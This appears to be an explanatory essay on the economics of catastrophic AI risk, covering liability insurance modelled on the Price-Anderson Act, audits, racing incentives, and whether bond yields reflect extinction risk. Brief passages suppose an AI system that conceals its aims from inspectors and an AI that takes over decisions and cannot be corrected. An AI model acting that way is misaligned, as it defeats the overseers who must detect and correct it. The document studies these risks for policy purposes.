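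Terrorism insurance, by contrast, shows how insurers can miss a danger. Before September 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and they quickly excluded terrorism or raised their prices. Trout concludes that insurers do reasonably well with dangers they have thought about and badly with those they have not. People have at least thought about losing control of an AI system, but insurers have no operating record comparable to nuclear power's reactor-years from which to estimate the risk.

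#### Why the largest risks stay uninsured

Car insurance works because accidents happen to a few drivers at a time, so everyone else's premiums can pay for them. An AI catastrophe could bring claims from millions of people in the same week. US property and casualty insurers together hold about $1.1 trillion beyond what they expect to owe, which is about a ninth of the $10 trillion in the invented example.

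A policy for the entire $10 trillion would cost at least $10 billion, and the laboratory would then face the full expected harm. But the most cover a company can assemble is about $20 billion. The fair price for that much cover against a 0.1 per cent risk is only $20 million, which closes hardly any of the $9.9 billion gap. With so little cover available, a laboratory would learn more about the danger from being inspected than from paying the premium.

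Trout thinks that insuring lesser catastrophes would still reduce extinction risk to the extent that the two have the same causes. This is plausible for theft of a dangerous model, because better security would prevent the theft regardless of the thief's intentions. It is less plausible for a system that conceals its aims, because the insurer might see nothing wrong with it.

### The precedent of nuclear power

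When private companies began planning nuclear power stations in the 1950s, insurers would not offer enough cover and utilities would not build without it. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which requires insurance, makes reactor owners share the cost of a large accident, and limits how much they pay altogether. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) set out how it works:

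1. The owner of each site buys $500 million of private insurance, the most that insurers offer.
2. If the damage is greater, the owners of all 95 participating reactors contribute up to about $158 million for each one, whoever had the accident. This adds about $15 billion.
3. A surcharge of up to 5 per cent brings the total to about $16.3 billion. Congress would have to decide who pays for anything beyond that.

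After a severe release of radiation, the owners must also give up most of their legal defences, which makes their liability close to strict. Victims can therefore expect compensation without proving who was careless. When the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes. The accident led to the largest claims so far, about $71 million, and nobody has ever needed the second layer.

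A worse accident could easily exhaust the scheme. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. It involved three reactors, for which the American limit would be $47.8 billion. Payments from the second layer would also be slow, because owners have to contribute at most $24.7 million a year for each reactor, so the full contribution takes more than six years. Critics call the limit a subsidy, because the industry does not have to pay for damage above it.

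#### Copying the scheme for AI

In an earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout proposed the nuclear model for AI disasters. The developer alone would be liable, without proof of fault, up to a fixed limit. He argued that the limit need not make companies less careful, because bankruptcy already limits what they can lose.

That argument holds only if the liability limit is at least as high as the company's worth. In the invented example, a limit of $16.3 billion would reduce the laboratory's expected loss from $100 million to $16.3 million, and its owners would have even less reason to care about the danger. The nuclear limit would also protect most of the value of a company worth as much as Anthropic.

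The shared second layer might be more useful. A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make AI companies jointly cover the damages that one of them could not pay, with riskier companies contributing more. Each company would then lose money through its competitors' carelessness, which would give it a reason to watch them. But the proposal suggests estimating risk from factors such as computing power and AI revenue, so a careful company might pay as much as a careless one of the same size unless the formula also accounted for inspections.

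The Price-Anderson Act also covers the contractors that run the government's nuclear weapons laboratories, but the government pays for all the damage these contractors cause. It can fine them for breaking safety rules, and their employees can face criminal penalties for deliberate violations. A state AI project that used contractors in this way would remove the threat of liability and depend on fines, prosecution and supervision.

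### What insurers are doing about AI

Most AI accidents so far have been small enough for ordinary business insurance. Insurance brokers told Trout that existing policies would probably cover most losses from false answers or copied material. But these policies limit the payment for each claim, and they almost always exclude acts of war, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of power grids or other critical infrastructure. They therefore offered little cover for an AI catastrophe even before insurers began to exclude AI itself. In late 2025 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, was introducing exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

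Anthropic told prospective shareholders in 2026 that it might not be able to insure itself adequately. In its prospectus, quoted by CBS News, the company said that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

Trout wants the law to require the few companies at the frontier to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance, including cover for the catastrophes that insurers normally exclude. A company could not buy the policy from its own subsidiary, as many large corporations do for other risks, because a subsidiary would be unlikely to refuse to insure its parent. He hopes the companies would set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as nuclear operators did for damage to their own plants. If they failed to agree, the government would force private insurers to form a joint pool.

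His conversations with insurers suggest that they are reluctant to cover AI. They might charge 6 to 10 per cent of the maximum payment each year for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and would probably refuse to provide more than $500 million. The owner of a single nuclear reactor pays about $1.1 million a year for $500 million of cover, or 0.22 per cent. AI cover would therefore cost roughly 30 to 45 times as much per dollar of cover, probably mainly because insurers know so little about the risk.

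Even so, a laboratory could easily afford the premium. At 10 per cent, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, about what Anthropic has committed to spend on computing in a day. The insurer's power to refuse cover would matter more than the price. If the law forbade training without a policy, as Weil proposes, an insurer who distrusted a company's precautions could stop the work. Trout regards a complete halt for lack of insurance as a failure, so he would compel insurers to take part. Someone more worried about extinction might think insurers would be most useful when they refused.

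The government could take on the part of the risk that private insurers refuse to cover. Trout suggests that it charge developers a premium based on how dangerous their systems are. For extinction, this premium would in effect be a tax, because the government, like a company, could not compensate the dead. Unlike punitive damages, the tax could be collected even if no warning accident ever happened. But officials would then have to estimate the danger without the evidence that an accident provides.

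### Audits and the power to stop

Safety rules can restrain a company that could never pay for the harm it might cause, because the company has to follow them before an accident happens. But Shavell points out that the rules are only as good as the regulator's knowledge, and that they do not charge the company for the danger that remains. He suspects that combining rules, liability and insurance would work better than using any one of them alone.

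For AI, much of that knowledge would have to come from outsiders who audit the laboratories. Whether these auditors can protect anyone depends a good deal on who pays them and what happens when they find a serious problem. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many top-rated securities later failed.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, explain how they use outside assessors, and report serious incidents to the state. The law does not require them to hire an auditor, so they normally choose and pay any outsider who checks their work. It also gives nobody the power to stop a training run. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million, about what Anthropic has committed to spend on computing every eight minutes.

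New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires safety plans and incident reports. Its fines rise to $3 million for repeated violations. Fines of that size will not make a laboratory delay a valuable model, but the reports could give courts and insurers evidence they now lack.

The European Union can impose far larger penalties. Under its AI Act, a developer of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Based on its revenue for the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic could owe about $2 billion. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them at their own expense, and the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate them too. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. That is a strong commercial threat, but it comes too late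 if a model becomes dangerous while a laboratory is still training it or using it privately.

Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor. The auditor can report to the company's board, but because the accord is voluntary, it gives nobody the legal power to halt anything. A company could also replace an auditor it found too strict.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed placing independent evaluators inside the laboratories. Anthropic committed to doing this, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would too. Evaluators who worked there every day could examine models that customers never see and that an annual audit might miss. But they would depend on the company for access, and a promise gives them no legal right to stop a training run.

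An insurer's inspector has a stronger reason to find faults than an auditor whom the laboratory hires, because the insurer loses money if the inspector overlooks one. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers US reactors, inspects each site and can add a surcharge for poor engineering. Trout reports that the pool's ratings agree fairly well with those of the public regulator. But an insurer whose policy pays at most $2 billion loses the same amount in a $2 billion accident as in a far larger one, so it has no financial reason to take special care over the risk of extinction.

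## Whether a developer has enough reason of its own to avoid extinction

Even if insurers and shareholders could lose only a little money in a disaster, they and the laboratory's managers would die in an extinction. Defenders of private capital therefore say that a developer doesn't need lawsuits or regulators to make it careful, because its owners and staff want to stay alive.

AI developers want to avoid extinction, but how much a company spends on safety depends on what the company itself would lose, which is a tiny part of what everyone would lose.

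### How much of the loss falls on the developer

Andrew Leigh, an economist and a minister in the Australian government, wrote the problem as an inequality in a lecture published as the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026):

MSB(M) > MPB(M)

M is the effort somebody puts into reducing the danger. MSB is the benefit to society of a little more effort, and MPB is the benefit to whoever makes that effort.

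Leigh gives five reasons for the gap. People not yet born have the most to lose, but they cannot vote, sue or buy insurance. Safety is a public good, so countries wait for one another to pay for it. Companies earn more from new capabilities than from safeguards. Nobody can measure the danger well, so the usual estimate may be too low. Politicians get little credit for a disaster that never happens. All five reasons affect governments as well as companies, and Leigh draws no conclusion from them about who should own the laboratories.

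Some invented figures show how large the gap could be. Suppose a safety measure would cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and a life is worth $1 million on average across the world. That value is lower than the one American regulators use because most people are much poorer than Americans.

- For everyone, 8 billion lives at $1 million each come to $8,000 trillion. A thousandth of that is $8 trillion.
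- For a company worth $1.5 trillion, with 10,000 insiders who value their own lives at $10 million each, the total loss is $1.6 trillion. A thousandth of that is $1.6 billion.

The measure is worth 5,000 times as much to the world as to the company. If it cost $10 billion, the benefit to humanity would far exceed the cost, but the company would turn it down.

The insiders' own deaths account for only $100 million of the $1.6 billion. The $100 million may be too low, since rich people will usually pay more to stay alive. But even if each insider valued their own life at $1 billion, the company would pay only $11.5 billion, about a seven-hundredth of what the measure is worth to everyone.

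Employees' shares could also give them a reason to accept more risk. If an early release raised Anthropic's share price by 1 per cent, the average employee, with about $44 million of shares, would gain $440,000. An employee who valued her life at $100 million would accept up to 0.44 percentage points of extra risk of extinction for this sum. If each life in the rest of the world is valued at $1 million, the same extra risk would cost the rest of the world about $35 trillion.

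#### Investors who own a share of everything

Many large investors, such as pension funds, own a small part of almost every listed company. Extinction would wipe out all their holdings, so they have more to lose than the owners of a single laboratory. Suppose the world's listed companies are worth $150 trillion and the same investors own them all. The safety measure would then be worth $150 billion to them. That is nearly a hundred times its value to the company, but less than 2 per cent of its value to the world.

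These investors would also die. If 500 million people owned the shares, many of them through pensions, and valued their lives at $5 million each, their lives would add $2.5 trillion. Together they would have about a third as much reason to pay for the measure as everyone combined.

Very wide ownership could in principle make a company much more careful, but it also leaves each owner with almost no influence. A saver with a few hundred dollars in an AI company cannot change what it does, and her pension fund manager's job is to earn her money, not to weigh her chance of survival.

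### How much the public should spend

Economists have tried to estimate what reducing extinction risk would be worth. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, started from the $10 million at which American regulators value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US output per head of about $85,000.

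How much people should actually spend depends on how much safety the money would buy. Charles Jones, who teaches at Stanford, derives this rule:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here s is the share of national income spent on safety, and effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when that spending rises by 1 per cent. The value of life is about 180, because $10 million is roughly 180 years of an average American's consumption. With a risk of 1 per cent and a cautious guess of 0.01 for effectiveness, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 0.018, so the country should spend a little under 2 per cent of its income on safety.

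His full model gives higher figures. In the baseline, AI brings a one-time 1 per cent risk of extinction ten years from now. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy would be to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade. If people also cared about one future generation as large as the present one, the figure would be 29.5 per cent.

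Since nobody knows the true values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, with the risk varying between zero and 2 per cent. The right amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65.1 per cent of the simulations and zero in the 33.1 per cent where the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. Leigh mistakenly quotes the average, rounded to 8 per cent, as the baseline result.

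For the United States, 1 per cent of GDP is about $290 billion a year, or $850 a person. The $290 billion is about two-fifths of what the four big technology companies planned to invest in 2026. The effectiveness of spending is the least certain number. It is hard to know what a trillion dollars of safety research would achieve when researchers do not yet agree on which methods work. Someone who thinks the risk is only 0.1 per cent can accept the whole model and still conclude that the country should spend nothing.

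Jones calls the main result selfish because it leaves out future generations, but he assumes that everybody pays together. If only one selfish person spent $850 on AI safety, her own chance of survival would hardly change, so she would do better to keep the money. Jones draws a comparison with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. They did so partly because staying at home made each of them safer, which it would not do against extinction. He concludes that the laboratories impose "huge externalities" on others, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

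#### How large a gamble people would accept

Jones takes it for granted that somebody will build advanced AI. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner ask whether people should want it at all. They describe four steps, each with its own probability. AI that can do every job arrives (p₁), it takes over the important decisions (p₂), and its aims turn out to conflict with human welfare (p₃). If its aims are good at first, people may still be unable to correct it when something changes later (p₄). The chance of disaster is

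p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

With invented values of 80, 50, 20 and 10 per cent, the total is 11.2 per cent, made up of 8 per cent from bad aims at the start and 3.2 per cent from later failures.

Growiec and Prettner then compare a safe world, in which consumption grows by 1.75 per cent a year, with one in which AI takes over and consumption grows by 30 per cent a year if all goes well. They assume that people discount the future by 3 per cent a year. The acceptable risk of immediate extinction depends almost entirely on Trammell and Aschenbrenner's γ, the speed at which extra consumption loses its value. A planner acting for humanity would accept a risk of about 1 in 100,000 if γ is 2, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, and a risk of 45 per cent if γ is 1.

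The tiny figure depends on an assumption, implied by the published results, that people today consume about 47,000 times the bare minimum for survival. With γ at 2, anyone so far above the minimum already has almost all the well-being that money can bring, so faster growth would add almost nothing. If people started at 50 times the minimum instead, the acceptable risk under the same formula would be about 1 per cent.

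In another of their results, even with γ at 1, people would give up 87.5 per cent of their consumption every year, for ever, to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, because in an economy growing by 30 per cent a year, the sacrifice puts their consumption only about seven years behind.

The difference between 1 in 100,000 and 45 per cent also matters for the owners' own motives. Growiec and Prettner suspect that the heads of leading laboratories are less averse to risk than most people, because they succeeded in business by taking chances. If so, a founder could give full weight to his own death and still accept a risk that most of the public would refuse. According to the same paper, Altman, Amodei and Musk have estimated the chance of disaster at about 10 to 25 per cent, and all three have continued to build AI.

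### Whether one refusal makes any difference

They may also behave this way because they expect somebody else to build the technology if they stop. In *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*, an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Smith College economist James Miller made this argument about investors.

Miller argues that if an asteroid might destroy the Earth, people should bet everything they own that it will miss, because they will collect if it does and will have no use for the money if it doesn't. He then imagines a company that will make its investors rich, fail, or destroy the value of money, perhaps by killing everyone. An investor who thinks only about returns will ignore the third outcome, because money would be useless.

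As an invented example, suppose a company has two research plans, each with a 10 per cent chance of making investors rich. The ordinary plan otherwise fails harmlessly. The dangerous plan has a 60 per cent chance of causing extinction and a 30 per cent chance of failing harmlessly. Among the outcomes where money still matters, the ordinary plan makes investors rich in 10 out of 100 and the dangerous plan in 10 out of 40. Investors would therefore find the dangerous plan two and a half times as attractive, although it is no more likely to succeed. Miller warned in *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business* (2012) that such a company might even make its software incompatible with a design for safe AI.

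The interviewer objected that nobody can stop an asteroid, whereas investors can refuse to fund a dangerous company. Miller replied with a story about a mine that contains a precious metal and perhaps a monster that would destroy civilisation. If one investor refuses to fund the mine, he argued, someone who doesn't believe in monsters will do so instead, and if the mine closes, another company or an army will open it later. He concluded that an investor may as well share the profit, since refusing doesn't remove the danger.

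For Miller, then, a selfish investor considers how much her own money adds to the danger, which is usually close to nothing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a related point about developers. In its model, whoever launches first gains a large advantage, and a catastrophe harms every player equally. Each player therefore launches as though there were no danger, however severe the catastrophe would be.

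In a comment published with Miller's chapter, the economist Robin Hanson accepts the logic but calls the assumptions "quite extreme, and quite unlikely", because Miller imagines one listed company building the whole system and remaking the world overnight. Hanson expects an industry of many firms that each make small improvements. In *Miller’s Singularity Rising*, he also doubts that an AI could go from human level to overwhelming power within weeks. Miller concedes that his analysis is worthless to anyone who thinks such a leap sufficiently unlikely.

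He concedes more than he needs to. Hanson's criticism weakens the asteroid argument, which depends on a sudden end to the value of money. The mine argument works better in an industry with many companies, since each investor then matters less.

This argument fails for people whose refusal would matter. A saver who sells her shares changes nothing, but only a few companies can supply the tens of billions of dollars or the chips that a frontier laboratory needs. There are only about five leading American laboratories. If the head of one stopped, the others would probably continue, but they would have one fewer close competitor.

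Hanson adds in a comment that most unlisted American firms have a manager who is also the controlling shareholder. Such a person would think about outcomes in which money is useless, because he would have to live or die in them. This is a fair point in favour of private owners over anonymous shareholders, but he would still be weighing only his own life, or his family's, when extinction would kill 8 billion people.

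A person does not have to be selfish to release a model that might threaten humanity. In *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022), Katja Grace imagines a researcher deciding whether to release the largest model so far. He thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it threatens humanity. Even if he cares ten times as much about humanity's future as about his career, that 1 per cent risk matters only a tenth as much to him as his career, which would suffer badly if he called off the project.

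### Racing when everyone loses from a disaster

Competition gives a developer a further reason to accept danger, because a careful company may lose the market to a careless one. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such a race, in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. A disaster is the worst outcome for every team, as the defenders of private capital would expect.

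1. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
3. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Here e is enmity. At 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

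Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the gain is εse/µ. But with n teams it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The cost is therefore ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

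s = µ/(en)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With µ equal to 1, the chance of disaster is:

| Teams | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

Five bitter rivals run an 80 per cent risk of the outcome they all most want to avoid. The percentages depend on how much speed a team gains by cutting corners, so they are not forecasts. If µ were 2, two bitter rivals would choose complete safety.

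The race can become more dangerous when teams know more. When each of the two bitter rivals learns its own capability, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a team that finds it is weak takes more risks to catch up.

Later models show when fear of a shared disaster is enough to slow a race. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed from moment to moment. If the danger is low, both race forever. At intermediate levels, the firms may keep racing or keep holding back, depending on what each expects the other to do. They are more likely to hold back when the danger is higher, when safety progresses faster, or when they are more patient. So the owners' wish to survive can restrain them, at least when the danger is large and each firm can see what the other is doing.

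#### What the laboratories would choose together

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares how three laboratories act when they compete and how they would act under a common rule. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, takes his starting figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, AI goes from automating programming to surpassing the best human scientists in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe.

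He asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the accumulated danger before a laboratory will accept it. Under a rule common to all laboratories, a reduction of 0.25 per cent is enough, which makes up for receiving profits later. A competing laboratory requires 8.3 per cent. Of this, 0.25 percentage points make up for the later profits, 0.5 arise because the laboratory counts only a third of the danger it adds, and 7.5 make up for the customers and market position it might lose to a rival.

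| | Duration | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories race | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed does not help to win the market | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule is the pace that would best serve the three companies' own interests, and it does not count the lives of anyone outside them. The owners therefore have enough at stake to want a much slower race, but none of them can get one alone. A laboratory that slows down by itself reduces the risk much less than the common rule would.

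These results depend partly on how Gan set up the model. He chose the strength of the commercial contest to make the laboratories race through in 18 months, so the result is not evidence that real laboratories would be so reckless. The importance of the contest also depends on the order in which he changes the model. The contest explains 91 per cent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule if he removes it first, but 39 per cent if he first makes each laboratory count all the danger it adds.

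The model also gives reason to doubt that safety requirements alone would be enough. If every laboratory had to use 25 per cent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. The laboratories would respond by moving more computing power from customers into making their models more capable, which would keep the chance from falling further. For the same reason, Gan expects the audits under the White House accord not to change the pace of the race.

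### A company and a state facing the same choice

The effect of ownership is easier to see in a simpler version of the race. Suppose carelessness raises a developer's chance of winning by 30 percentage points and the chance of extinction by 5. It pays if

0.30 × prize > 0.05 × loss

which is true whenever the developer's loss is less than six times the prize. All the figures that follow are invented.

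The company in the earlier example would lose $1.6 trillion from extinction. If the prize is $1 trillion, being careless has an expected gain of $300 billion and an expected loss of $80 billion, so the company goes ahead even after counting the lives of its own insiders.

A state has more to win, say $10 trillion, but it also has far more to lose. If it values its 340 million citizens at $10 million each and gives no weight to foreigners, its loss from extinction is $3,400 trillion. Carelessness would bring an expected gain of $3 trillion and an expected loss of $170 trillion, so the state takes care.

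This is a good argument for public control, but it assumes that officials believe the danger is real. Suppose they think that carelessness adds only 0.05 percentage points to the risk of extinction. The expected loss would then fall to $1.7 trillion, less than the $3 trillion gain, and the state would become as careless as the company.

Each developer has a level of added risk at which carelessness stops paying, equal to 0.30 × prize ÷ loss:

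| Developer | Prize | Loss | Carelessness pays below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | $1 trillion | $1.6 trillion | 19 points |
| Owners of the whole market | $1 trillion | $150 trillion | 0.2 points |
| State | $10 trillion | $3,400 trillion | 0.09 points |

The figure for the owners of the whole market leaves out the value they place on their own lives. It also overstates what they would gain, because they own the rival laboratories too and benefit little when one takes customers from another. Even with these flaws, the figure implies that they would be almost as careful as the state if they had any say.

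The state's limit is about 200 times as strict as the company's, but people's beliefs about the danger differ by at least as much. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Leigh describes, the typical answer for the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording. Others put it close to zero. These are estimates of the total danger, and the part that carelessness adds is even harder to judge. A president who agreed with the sceptics would race despite the stricter limit, while a chief executive who thought carelessness added 20 percentage points to the risk would not.

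Officials could also believe the full 5 points and still be careless. If they gave their citizens' lives only a hundredth of their proper weight, perhaps because the disaster would probably come after they left office, the expected loss would again be $1.7 trillion. Like Katzke and Futerman, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is in a state's own interest, partly because racing makes rivals more likely to race. A state that expected this would count on an advantage of less than 30 points and would have less reason to be careless.

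Better evidence would help with a state that underestimates the danger. Once officials learned that carelessness added 5 percentage points to the risk of extinction, rather than 0.05, they would stop being careless. The same evidence would not change the company's behavior, because the company already believes the 5-point figure and still expects to gain from carelessness.

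## Whether share and bond prices can reflect extinction risk

Companies and governments could both act on a mistaken estimate of the danger, so an estimate from people who lose money when they are wrong would help. Investors make such estimates about many things, including wheat harvests and elections. If investors thought an AI laboratory might destroy the world, one might expect its shares to be cheap.

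### How a price comes to carry information

Suppose shares in a drug company trade at $50. A chemist reads the published trial results and concludes that the company's main drug does not work and the shares are worth $30. She can borrow a share, sell it for $50, buy one back for $30 once the bad news has spread, and return it to the lender. She keeps $20, less a fee for the loan. Her sale also pushes the price down slightly, and others who reach the same conclusion push it down further. Someone who has never looked at the trial can then learn something from the price.

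This works because the chemist collects her profit after her prediction comes true. If she had correctly predicted human extinction, she would not be alive to collect it.

### Why extinction drops out of most prices

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) point out in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that extinction would make every share and bond worthless. For example, investors might expect an AI company's share to be worth $120 in ten years and a government bond to be worth $100. If they come to believe there is a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies before then, the expected values fall to $108 and $90. The share is still worth 1.2 times as much as the bond, so investors have no new reason to sell one and buy the other.

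*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) shows that for any two assets that pay out on the same date, the ratio of their prices depends only on what investors expect in scenarios where money still has value.

Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, have the same problem. A contract that pays $1 if AI kills everyone by 2036 is worth nothing even to someone certain of that outcome, because she would be dead when it paid. The opposite contract pays $1 if people survive, and so does a government bond that matures on the same day, so the two should cost about the same however great the danger. A pessimist could sell the survival contract, but an exchange would normally make her set aside the dollar she might owe, so she could not spend it before the contract ended. Forecasting websites that award points instead of money have the same problem, because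 people who wrongly predicted survival would not be alive to lose points.

Extinction risk can still affect the price of AI shares indirectly. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a sudden leap in AI that makes AI companies enormously valuable, and half of such leaps would kill everyone. Only about 5 per cent of the futures with survivors contain a leap, so investors will pay less for AI shares than if every leap were harmless. But they would pay about the same reduced price if they thought leaps were harmless and half as likely, so an observer cannot tell from the price which of these they believe.

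The effect may also be tiny. In *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), Andrew Chen models a sudden leap with a yearly probability of 0.1 per cent. When he raises the chance that the leap causes extinction from zero to 20 per cent, the price of AI shares falls only from 10.4 to 10.2 times their yearly dividends.

### The interest rate as an exception

A pessimist can profit from a bet on extinction if she is paid before it happens. Suppose an optimist gives her $100 today, and she promises to pay him $150 in ten years if they are both alive. She can spend the $100 in the meantime. The bet suits him too, because at an ordinary interest rate of 3 per cent his $100 would have grown to only $134. The bet is a loan at about 4.1 per cent a year. Someone who would normally borrow at 3 per cent would gain by accepting it if she puts the chance of extinction within ten years above roughly 10 per cent.

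If many people thought as she does, interest rates would rise across the economy. People who expect to die have less reason to save, so banks and governments would have to offer more to attract savings. A standard formula gives the real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting inflation:

interest rate = impatience + yearly extinction probability + γ × growth

Impatience is how strongly people prefer to enjoy things sooner, even when they are sure to be alive later. γ is the same number as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, and here it reflects how much people dislike being poor in one period and rich in another. Growth raises the rate because people who expect to be richer later want to spend some of that wealth now.

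If impatience is 1 per cent, extinction risk is zero, growth is 2 per cent and γ is 1, the interest rate is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 per cent. A yearly extinction risk of 1 per cent raises it to 4 per cent, close to the rate on the pessimist's loan.

Faster growth has the same effect, though. With 3 per cent growth and no extinction risk, the rate would also be 4 per cent. Chow and colleagues calculate that growth of 30 per cent a year, which some researchers think advanced AI could bring, would raise the rate to 31 per cent. A very high rate could therefore mean that investors expect AI to make everyone rich or that they expect it to kill everyone.

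A low real interest rate is evidence that investors expect neither transformative growth from AI nor extinction. In a 2023 post, Chow and colleagues observed that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either AI was unlikely to transform the economy in that time or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would. Interest rates still did not reflect growth on that scale in March 2026, when Halperin discussed the reasons in the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

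#### Evidence that growth and death affect saving

Chow and colleagues compared interest rates with professional growth forecasts in up to 89 countries. When forecasters raised their growth forecast by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. But growth forecasts explained at most about a quarter of the variation in rates, and usually far less.

The argument that expecting to die early reduces saving relies on studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which usually kills by about 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people plan less for a future they do not expect to see. However, a medical test is much harder to dismiss than an argument about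 AI, and there is little research on how a danger to a whole population affects saving.

#### How much danger an interest rate could hide

Even if everyone believed the danger was real, its effect on long-term rates could be small. A 10 per cent chance of extinction spread over thirty years would add only about 0.35 percentage points to a thirty-year rate. A 1 per cent chance, which amounts to 80 million expected deaths, would add about 0.03 points. For comparison, the yield on ten-year US government bonds slipped by 0.02 points on 20 November 2026 as gloom about shares drove investors towards the safety of bonds, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares tumble 10% after blockbuster IPO, erase debut gains*. (A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer gets at the current price.)

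Many other things move interest rates much more. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that US Federal Reserve officials disagree about AI's effect on rates. Fed governor Stephen Miran argued in 2025 that tariffs and other fiscal policies were strongly pulling down the underlying rate. Such effects could easily hide a small rise caused by fear of extinction.

A trader who knows that a bond is mispriced also has less reason to correct its price than the chemist had to correct a share price. If the real yield on a thirty-year bond that makes a single payment at the end rose from 3 to 4 per cent, its price would fall by about 25 per cent, and a trader who had bet against it would make a lot of money. But she would benefit only if other investors came to share her fear early enough for her to spend the money before the catastrophe.

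The formula may also fail for growth. AI might bring new products that people want so much that extra money stays valuable however rich they become. Growth would then not raise interest rates, but extinction risk still would. Low rates would be weak evidence about how soon AI will transform the economy, but they would still suggest that people do not widely expect extinction soon.

A higher interest rate would apply to all borrowers, not just the companies creating the danger. A baker who borrowed to buy an oven would pay the extra percentage point too. Projects with distant benefits, such as long-term safety research, would lose the most value. A benefit of $100 in fifty years is worth $23 today at 3 per cent but only $14 at 4 per cent. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) similarly argues that people who acknowledge a risk of extinction have less incentive to prevent it, because the risk makes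 them care less about the future.

### Bond yields around the release of new models

Andrews and Farboodi looked for signs that investors change their expectations when AI improves. They measured the yields on US government bonds before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They chose bonds because the price of a laboratory's shares also depends on its own profits, whereas a government bond has no direct connection with AI.

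Yields fell. The average decline was more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks after a release. An earlier version of the study, with 15 releases, found a fall too. (MIT Sloan described it as a fall in bond prices, but prices rise when yields fall.)

To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases. They also split the releases into two groups using Metaculus, a website where people forecast events without betting money. Its typical forecast for the arrival of general AI moved closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of the other 13. The table gives the probability that random dates would produce a change in yields at least as extreme as the real dates did, after allowing for the number of bonds tested.

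| Releases | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| Forecast moved closer | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| Forecast moved away | 97.6% | 74.4% |

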